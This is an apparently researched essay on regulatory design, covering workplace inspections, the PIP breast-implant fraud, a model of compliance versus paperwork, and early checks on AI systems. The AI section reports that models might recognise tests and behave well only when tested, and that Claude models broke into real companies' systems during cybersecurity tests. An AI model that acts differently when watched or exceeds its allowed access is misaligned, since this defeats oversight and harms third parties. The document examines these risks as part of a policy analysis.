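California's workplace safety agency chose some of the workplaces it inspected in hazardous industries at random, which is close to a randomized trial. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not.

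Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs employers keep for inspectors, which a firm may fill in more carefully after an inspection.

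This is stronger evidence than the FDA study because a lottery decided which workplaces were inspected. The inspections, together with any penalties that followed, made workplaces safer. The study doesn't show how many of the hazards inspectors found, and it concerns injuries to workers, not faults in products. An inspector can see whether a saw has a guard to protect its user, but faults in the gel inside a breast implant are harder to detect.

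### How PIP kept its certificate

In Europe, notified bodies check medical devices that carry more than a low risk. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, much as firms chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system. Notified bodies are mostly larger than Gujarat's audit firms and have more reputation to lose, which ought to make them more careful. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few big auditors gives better incentives, but they cite recent American history as evidence that reputation alone does not keep reports reliable.

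The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, approved the implant's design and certified PIP's quality management system. The design documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors failed for years to notice that PIP was using unapproved gel in its breast implants. A German woman who had PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, but had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the gel from the auditors.

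The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures in patients' implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

The woman argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not buying enough of the approved gel. The court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or look at business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have met its general legal duties, which were mostly to check whether PIP's documents and procedures were in order, and still have missed the fraud.

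PIP was one determined fraud, so it is weak evidence of how many ordinary faults notified bodies catch or miss. But it exposed a general weakness in audits, because any firm can choose what to show an auditor who announces the visit and reads the files.

### What Europe changed

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made these visits mandatory but reduced the minimum frequency to once every five years. During a visit the notified body must test a sample of the devices or of the production process, and it can also sample devices already on the market.

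To limit familiarity, the regulation also generally bars a lead auditor from leading or attending audits of the same maker for more than three consecutive years. This limit is looser than the rotation Ball and colleagues studied, in which the extra risk had already appeared by the second visit.

A maker that can expect one surprise visit in five years has about a 20% chance of a visit each year, similar to the chance of a back-check in Gujarat. But in Gujarat someone else checked the auditor's work, whereas under the EU rules the same notified body that the maker chose and pays makes the surprise visit. The closest EU equivalent to a back-check is that national authorities must review a sample of the notified bodies' assessments of technical and clinical documents. That review might catch a careless reading of a file, but it wouldn't have caught PIP, because its files described the right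 gel.

Stricter rules for notified bodies made them scarce. Each had to apply for designation again, and only about 20 had it when the regulation took effect. Meanwhile, makers needed new certificates for devices already on sale for years, and more clinical evidence for many of them. The EU worried that hospitals would run short of devices, so in 2023 it gave makers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to switch, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision to cut costs and delays, which would also end the fixed five-year limit on certificates. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal before it becomes law.

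It will be hard to tell from incident reports whether the regulation made devices safer, because it also shortened the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 30 days to 15. The extensions also mean that devices with old and new certificates are on sale at the same time, so simply comparing the years before and after 2021 is almost useless. But where a registry records every implant, this overlap would let researchers compare similar devices that moved to the new rules at different times and see whether those that moved early began to fail less often.

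## Which design features separated real improvement from paperwork?

A device maker that expects a visit from its notified body next month can spend the time fixing its production line or tidying its files, and either may help it keep its certificate. How it divides the time depends on which benefits it more, and that depends largely on how the regulator designed the rule.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general model of workers who have several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The bonus may make the teacher work harder, but it also gives the teacher a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the exam doesn't test. It can also encourage cheating. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own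 performance rating.

An employer can encourage a neglected task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. If nobody can measure the neglected task, only the second option is left. A regulator that can't measure safety well therefore has to encourage it by making good test results and tidy files less useful to a firm with a mediocre product.

### A firm with two ways to pass

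A simple model in the same spirit shows how this works. Suppose a firm must reach a score S to keep its product on sale. It can put effort q into making the product better, or effort d into test results and documents. Each unit of q earns a points and each unit of d earns b points, so the firm needs

S = a·q + b·d

The effort costs the firm ½·c_q·q² + ½·c_d·d². The terms are squared because firms usually do the easy things first, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The numbers c_q and c_d set how expensive each kind of effort is.

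The firm looks for the cheapest way to reach S. One more unit of quality costs c_q·q and earns a points, so a point earned that way costs c_q·q/a. A point earned through documents costs c_d·d/b. If one kind of point were cheaper, the firm would shift effort towards it until the two cost the same. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

q/d = (a/c_q) / (b/c_d)

The mix therefore depends on how many points each kind of effort adds relative to its cost, not on the pass mark S. Raising S increases both kinds of effort in the same proportion.

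Suppose S = 10, a = b = 1, c_q = 4 and c_d = 1. Quality earns as many points as documents but is four times as expensive, so the firm chooses q = 2 and d = 8, at a cost of 40. If back-checks expose most of the dressed-up results and b falls to 0.25, the firm raises q to 8 and keeps d at 8, and its cost rises to 160. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a or b for a real rule, but we can use them to compare reforms.

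| Change from the starting point | Quality effort (q) | Test and document effort (d) | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Back-checks cut b to 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Back-checks cut b to 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 160 |
| The regulator doubles S to 20 | 4 | 16 | 160 |
| A cheaper remedy cuts c_q to 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Each unit of q avoids 10 in damages | 4 | 6 | 50 |

Better checks don't necessarily reduce paperwork. When b falls by half, each document earns fewer points, but documents are still a fairly cheap way to earn them, so the firm produces more. A firm can therefore be right that a reform added to its paperwork, even if the reform also improved its product.

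Doubling the pass mark costs the firm as much as making the back-checks stricter, but produces half as much quality and twice as much paperwork. Europe did something similar with diesel cars when it repeatedly tightened the emissions limit without changing the laboratory test.

Honest checking also raises the firm's cost of complying, fourfold in the example. If the expected penalty for failing is 100, the firm will comply at a cost of 40 but not at 160. Better checks could then leave the product worse than before, unless the penalty rises too. Real penalties often grow with the size of the violation, so a real firm might cut corners instead of giving up on compliance entirely, but the product could still end up worse.

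In this model paperwork never harms the product, because the cost of q doesn't depend on d. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that all tasks draw on the same limited attention, in which case a strong reward for the measurable task can be worse than none. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely put lateness penalties in a builder's contract, though delays can be very disruptive. A builder in a hurry would take less care with work the homeowner can't check. Commercial buyers, who can specify and monitor quality better, often include such penalties.

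By the same reasoning, a rule that rewards only documents could make products worse than having no rule, if the engineers who write the files also fix the faults. The device makers who told the FDA in 2011 that compliance came before quality may have been describing something like this.

### What each feature changes

Several features work mainly by lowering b. Measuring a product in real use lowers b because the maker can't prepare for every road or patient. It should also raise a, since a real improvement is more likely to show. Using an auditor that the firm neither chooses nor pays lowers b because a lenient auditor is an easy source of points. Random repeat checks lower b by making a false reading risky for the auditor. Rotating inspectors lowers b if they grow lenient with familiarity, but it may also lower a if newcomers miss more faults.

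Penalties tied to safety results make failure more expensive, giving the firm a reason to reach the required safety level. If regulators penalize missing forms instead, the firm will complete the forms without necessarily making the product safer.

c_q is lower when a product fails in a known way and the remedy is also known. In the example, cutting c_q from 4 to 1 raises quality effort from 2 to 5 and makes compliance cheaper, so the firm has little reason to fight the rule. When the remedy is known, the regulator can also require the part itself, which leaves the firm almost no way to earn the points through paperwork.

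Liability after sale penalizes harm regardless of the score. If each unit of quality saves the firm 10 in expected damages, quality effort doubles and paperwork falls. The National Academies give the example of maintenance staff who put out signs on wet floors because they fear someone will slip, with much the same result as if a rule had required the signs. Rogers cites estimates that liability costs device makers up to 3.8% of revenue, and puts Dow Corning's settlement over breast implants at $3.2 billion in 2023 dollars. But small firms can escape much of the cost through bankruptcy, and Rogers found that the share of claims against them ending in bankruptcy rose sharply after the FDA moved devices to its most lightly regulated class in the 1990s.

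Updating the rule with incident data raises a over time, because the score then includes some harm it used to miss. Letting firms choose their own methods helps them find cheaper ways to improve the product, which lowers c_q, but they may also find cheaper ways to pass the test, which lowers c_d.

### How good is the evidence for each feature?

The table ranks the features from best to least supported, based on the size and clarity of the effect as well as the study method. Liability ranks below the road emissions test even though its evidence comes from a natural experiment, which is usually stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. Several independent teams measured a large fall in diesel emissions, while the fall in injuries that may have come from liability was measured with a database that was changing at the time.

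| Feature | Effect in the model | Main cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker the firm neither chooses nor pays | Lowers b | Gujarat's assigned auditors; California's random inspections | Randomised, though Gujarat tested a package |
| Random repeat checks | Lowers b | Gujarat's back-checks | Randomised, in the same package |
| Measurement in real use | Lowers b, raises a | Europe's road emissions test | Before and after, with a large change |
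| A known failure with a known remedy | Lowers c_q | Stability control | Before and after, model by model |
| Penalties tied to results | Makes failing cost more | Gujarat's dirtiest plants; the FDA's 2011 report | A pattern within a randomised trial; testimony |
| Liability after sale | Penalises harm directly | Devices moved to Class I in the 1990s | Natural experiment, disputed |
| Freedom over method | Lowers c_q, sometimes c_d | American sulphur allowances; the OECD's survey of firms | Before and after; testimony |
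| Rotation of inspectors | Lowers b, may lower a | FDA inspections | Comparison of past inspections, not a trial |
| Incident data fed back into the rule | Raises a | Child-resistant caps; air bags | Case histories |

There is very good evidence that stability control saved lives. The claim that the rule worked because engineers already understood the failure is a judgement from one case, supported by the problems with the emergency braking rule.

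### Features that nobody tested alone

Almost none of these features varied while everything else stayed the same. The Gujarat trial, for example, tested its reforms only as a package. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from other fields that help a little in separating the effects. One found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was fairly high, which suggests that better pay achieves little without checks. The other compared the ratings that two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This is evidence that who pays matters in its own right, although credit ratings depend more on judgment than chimney readings do.

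In the Gujarat experiment, auditors in both groups scheduled their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day of the visit. Surprise visits by the same auditors might have cut pollution further, but nobody has tested them.

There is even less evidence that rotating auditors helps. Gujarat's old rules already required plants to change auditors after three years, and false reports were still common. This suggests that changing auditors achieves little if the plant chooses and pays each one, though it doesn't prove that rotation is useless.

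Europe's road test arrived together with fines, recalls and bad publicity, and American device makers that lost a legal defence in the 1990s escaped a review at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate in both cases. The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of a known remedy is between stability control and emergency braking. The same agency wrote both rules, and makers certify their own cars under both, but the emergency braking test is much stricter relative to what existing systems can do, so the rules differ in S as well as in c_q.

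A more basic problem is that with nine features and only about a dozen cases, someone who already knows how the cases turned out can always find features that fit. A fairer test would apply the list to a rule before anyone knows its results.

### Cases that don't fit the list

Some rules had one or more of these features and still produced mostly paperwork. American fish processors neither chose nor paid their government inspectors, but the inspectors could see little beyond the files. When German, French and British authorities ran the laboratory test on diesels themselves, nearly all the cars passed, because independent testing could not make up for a bad test. Diesel makers could have used exhaust treatment, a known remedy, but the test barely required it. Stability control worked without a strong test partly because carmakers were already fitting it by choice.

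The American laws that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals are harder to reconcile with the list. Releases fell faster where these laws applied, even though the plants reported their own figures and often didn't have to carry out their plans. The most likely explanation within the model is that planning helped firms find improvements that were cheaper than they had thought, which lowers c_q without any change in checking. That would also fit with the gains fading after a few years.

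Heart stents don't fit the known-remedy feature, because testing before sale was valuable even though nobody knew in advance how a new stent would fail. Large clinical trials can work in that situation because they measure real use in patients before the product goes on general sale, but they are too expensive for regulators to demand for every product. The FDA's equivalence check mostly compares documents about two devices. Dropping it for simple devices in 2015 did no detectable harm, so such a check may add little safety in the first place.

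### The limits of performance standards

American presidents of both parties have told agencies to prefer performance standards. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the case for them remains largely theoretical, since researchers have produced little evidence on how they work in practice. Performance standards also vary widely. They can set a precise number or a vague goal, measure something close to the harm or far from it, and put the burden of proof on the firm or the regulator. Evidence that one performance standard worked is therefore weak evidence that another will.

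Coglianese describes four pitfalls in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). One is conflict, as businesses and environmental groups have sued over flexible standards as readily as over rigid ones. Two more are fraud and "teaching to the test", in which firms appear to comply without achieving the standard's goal. The last is tunnel vision, in which firms meet a standard for one goal by sacrificing another.

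The two-effort model misses tunnel vision because it assumes that quality is a single thing. American regulators once required medicine bottles to pass a test of whether they resisted children. The makers complied, but many adults couldn't easily open the bottles either, and some left them open, which made it more likely that a child would swallow the pills. Regulators took years to add a test of whether adults could open them. Early air bags passed a test that used a dummy the size of an average man. They protected many people but killed some children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes, until the government added tests with dummies of other sizes. In both cases the makers met the tests honestly, and regulators learned what the tests had left out only after people were injured.

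Incident data can help regulators improve rules, but a regulator can collect the data and still not apply the lesson elsewhere. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested heavy truck engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that makers programmed the engines to pass these tests but pollute more on long drives, which released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The makers denied using defeat devices and settled the EPA's lawsuit for $83 million. Volkswagen later did much the same with cars for nearly seven years.

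The agency might have caught Volkswagen cheaply. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts that the company was caught after a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of its cars on the road. Coglianese concludes that a performance-based standard is only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor the outcome. It seems the regulator also has to choose to look, since measuring exhaust on the road was clearly possible by then.

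### Do strict tests conflict with freedom over method?

Strict tests, surprise visits and outside checkers mostly leave firms the freedom over method that Porter wanted them to have. A road test, for example, sets how the regulator measures a car but leaves the engine design to the maker.

In the model, strong checks and freedom over method reinforce each other. Suppose an engineer finds a method that halves the cost of real quality, c_q, while a consultant offers a trick that halves the cost of good-looking results, c_d. Under the weak checks at the starting point, the engineer's method saves the firm about 7 and the consultant's trick about 18. Under stronger checks, with b at 0.25, the method saves about 71 and the trick about 27. So when checks are weak, freedom over method mostly rewards finding ways to make results look good, while strong checks shift the reward to the real improvements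 Porter had in mind and make it much larger. These numbers are invented, but the effect may be part of the reason studies of flexible rules disagree so much, since they seldom record how well anyone checked the results.

When a regulator has no good test, it may need to prescribe parts, but doing so can block better designs. The stability control rule prescribed parts as well as a test, so it would have excluded a better design that lacked those parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that this was sensible. They describe constraints as "substitutes for performance incentives" and expect them to be common where performance is hard to assess. Regulators could prescribe parts only where measurement is poor and engineers agree on the remedy, and allow more freedom as measurement improves.

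Some products have neither a good test nor an agreed remedy. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think an AI system that brakes a car can reasonably be held to the same test as any other braking system. They doubt that one uniform test can cover general-purpose AI models, because the models have so many uses and change so quickly. They would instead require firms to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. The same reasoning led regulators to require hazard plans from food processors, and inspectors would again be able to see that a plan exists but not whether it is any good.

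## What have the first checks on AI systems produced?

Checks on AI systems are new, and few researchers have studied their results. The evidence so far comes from a New York City law on hiring software, the FDA's oversight of medical devices that use AI, a yearly score of what AI companies publish, and outside reviews of the AI company Anthropic's safety reports, done at its invitation. The strength of each source's evidence depends largely on whether the checker examined an AI system or read a description of one.

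### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using software to score, rank or reject job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also give candidates ten business days' notice, according to *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind AI decisions.

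The audit compares selection rates. Suppose a tool passes 25% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The auditor divides 20 by 25 and reports an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

An impact ratio gives direct but limited evidence about the system itself. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group but be useless for choosing staff. Local Law 144 audits also cover only race or ethnicity and sex, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, so they don't test for age discrimination. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

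The city's rules also leave open how much of the hiring process the auditor must examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole decision it feeds into, or some part of it. If a tool scores men and women alike but recruiters tend to ignore the women's scores, an audit of the tool alone will find nothing wrong. The auditor also decides what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the audits cover. They work for a firm that makes auditing software, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but they have also read many of the audits done under these rules.

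The employer commissions the audit, so it normally chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The city bars auditors who helped build or use the tool or who hold a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but auditors can still depend on the employer for next year's fee.

### Employers who posted nothing

An employer can avoid the audit by concluding that the law doesn't cover its software. The law applies only to tools whose output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as the interview is therefore outside the law, and hardly anyone but the employer knows how much weight the score gets.

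For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The missing reports don't prove that any employer broke the law, because an employer may not have used an automated hiring tool or may have decided that its tool was not covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

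Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but an employer that sees a bad ratio can keep it out of the public record by dropping the tool or deciding that the law doesn't apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among the same 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the state's auditors found 17 potential ones (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The auditors, like the department, couldn't be sure which companies the law covered,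 so some of the 17 may not be violations.

The department had particular trouble with employers who neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. FDA investigators can cite a device maker for a missing record because they know it must keep one, but New York's officials can't cite an employer for a missing bias audit until they find out what software it uses and how.

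Fines start at $500 for a first violation. The city can count each day of use as a separate violation, which would make the total much larger, but only if it catches the employer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Stricter enforcement could find many more violations.

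The student survey and the Comptroller's audit both measured whether employers followed the procedure, not whether hiring became less biased. The published audits can't show whether bias fell either, because employers didn't have to calculate these ratios before the law, and most employers in the survey haven't published any since.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices give better evidence about how AI systems perform, because a recall usually means something went wrong with the product. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, according to TechTarget. Most reached the market by showing equivalence to an older device. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route doesn't require a prospective study, which enrols patients and then follows their outcomes.

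*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, about 6%, were associated with 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. Devices with no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, the lead author, said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

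The count of 60 devices is easier to interpret than the count of 182 recalls, because one fault can lead to several recall notices and one notice can cover several devices. MedTech Dive also reports that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That probably exaggerates how early faults appear, because a device authorised in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time the researchers counted. The letter includes a survival curve, which accounts for this by counting each device only for as long as the researchers could observe it.

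The link between missing validation and recalls may not be causal. Most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies, and TechTarget reports that the recalled devices of established public companies often lacked validation. Such companies probably sell to more hospitals, so faults in their devices are more likely to be noticed. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which appears in one hospital in a hundred each year. A small firm tested its device on patients and sold it to 10 hospitals, while a large firm skipped the test and sold its device to 1,000. The chance that at least one hospital sees the fault in a year is about 10% for the small firm's device and almost 100% for the large firm's. The untested device would look far worse, even though both have the same fault. Large firms may also be better at tracking complaints and quicker to issue a recall.

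Risk could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because the FDA asks for clinical evidence mainly when a device is novel or risky. If so, validation is more useful than the association suggests. It is hard to tell which bias is larger without comparing devices of similar risk, age and sales.

Ren and Caiani (2026) found a similar pattern in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They examined 903 devices and found more recalls among those with missing information on supporting clinical studies. Their sample presumably includes many of the same devices, so this is only partly independent confirmation. Missing information also doesn't show that a device went untested, because a firm may have left its study out of the public file. And firms that keep poor files may make worse devices for other reasons, as Ball and colleagues' results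 on FDA inspections suggested.

Ren and Caiani estimated that devices with incorrect-use problems had 3.3 times the hazard of recall of devices without them. The interval is very wide, from 0.97 to 10.7, because the estimate is based on only 31 devices. If the effect is real, testing the software alone would miss part of the risk.

Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the *JAMA Health Forum* letter, but doesn't mention the department disputing any particular figure. It also cites a review which found that AI programs with strong clinical data before sale often did worse in varied real-world settings. So requiring AI devices to be validated on patients would probably catch some bad ones, but it wouldn't replace monitoring how they perform in hospitals.

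### Scores for what AI companies publish

Since 2023, a team of academics has graded the documents that companies publish about their general-purpose AI models in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that firms adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which records whether a company discloses a particular fact.

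Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The fall doesn't show that companies became that much more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45, so they account for only part of the fall. The tougher indicators may account for some of the rest.

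Scores also depend on who wrote the report. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models and the Index team wrote the reports for the other six. The team couldn't give Anthropic or DeepSeek credit for facts it couldn't find, whereas a company that prepares its own report can supply them. The models scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, also have successors now.

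The Index measures only what companies disclose. A company can earn credit for disclosing how it tests for a danger even if the test went badly, and a safe model will score poorly if its company discloses little. IBM's score of 95 is therefore no reason to think its model is the safest of the 13. Disclosure could still improve safety indirectly, because outside researchers need to know what a test was to criticise it, but the Index doesn't measure whether anyone used the information.

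Some of the evidence that would matter most is becoming private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information privately. It measured how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress. Private disclosure can work if the recipient has the skill and power to act on it, as a regulator might, but the public then has to trust the recipient.

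### Outside reviews of a company's safety case

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July of that year. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

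This part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is in effect a safety case, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft. Its main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that does so could behave well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesels did.

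Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

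An agreement based on the models' limited abilities stops holding as the models improve. The review is also evidence only about a document, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and the reviewers say that they changed none of their conclusions. Both sides deserve credit for this, but a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may still write more cautiously.

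METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence about the system came from ordinary use. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about whether AI might dangerously speed up research.

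Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic would rather give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access like that of its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings under the new terms, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them.

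Anthropic compares this arrangement to resident bank examiners. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. By December 15, 2026, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence, which might make the arrangement more like bank examination.

Deeper access has already given evaluators evidence they could not have gotten from the risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning.

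On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The review may have influenced this decision, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

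In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors can do much yet. Companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard for anyone, including an independent auditor, to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

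Outside checks can still expose faults that don't involve difficult questions of measurement. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

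The prospect of an outside review led to the discovery of a real incident before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, although it was relying on one of its own models to check the conduct of the others.

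## What does this record predict for AI conformity assessment?

Anthropic chose to let outsiders review its safety reports. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makers of "high-risk" AI systems will have to complete a conformity assessment before they sell them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of these duties until December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether they improve AI systems. But the Act takes its mechanisms, including harmonised standards and notified bodies, from European product law, so the record of cars, devices and factories gives some basis for predicting the results.

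An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as a medical device that already needs outside assessment, or because of how people use it. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which are in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, access to credit and public benefits, policing, border control and the courts.

### One CV-screening tool from start to finish

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells software that ranks job applications, and a retailer uses it to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

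The company first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the Act exempts listed tools that don't materially influence a decision, such as one that only sorts applications into folders. Tools that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, and ranking applicants by how well they suit a job almost certainly counts as profiling. The company therefore can't avoid the requirements through its own classification as easily as a New York employer can under Local Law 144. A provider that does claim the exemption must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. The 2026 amendments dropped the summary of those reasons from the database entry, which saves little work and gives outsiders less to question.

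The tool must then meet seven requirements. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, has the full wording.

| Requirement | What the company does | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Looks for ways the tool could harm applicants, such as marking down career breaks, and reduces them | Management-based |
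| Data | Checks that the training CVs are relevant and representative, and examines them for bias | Management-based |
| Technical file | Describes the design, data, tests and known limits | Documentation |
| Logs | Builds the tool so that it records its own operation | Design |
| Instructions | Informs employers how accurate the tool is and where it fails | Documentation |
| Human oversight | Lets a recruiter understand, question and override a ranking | Design |
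| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reaches an "appropriate" level and declares its accuracy | Performance, without a number |

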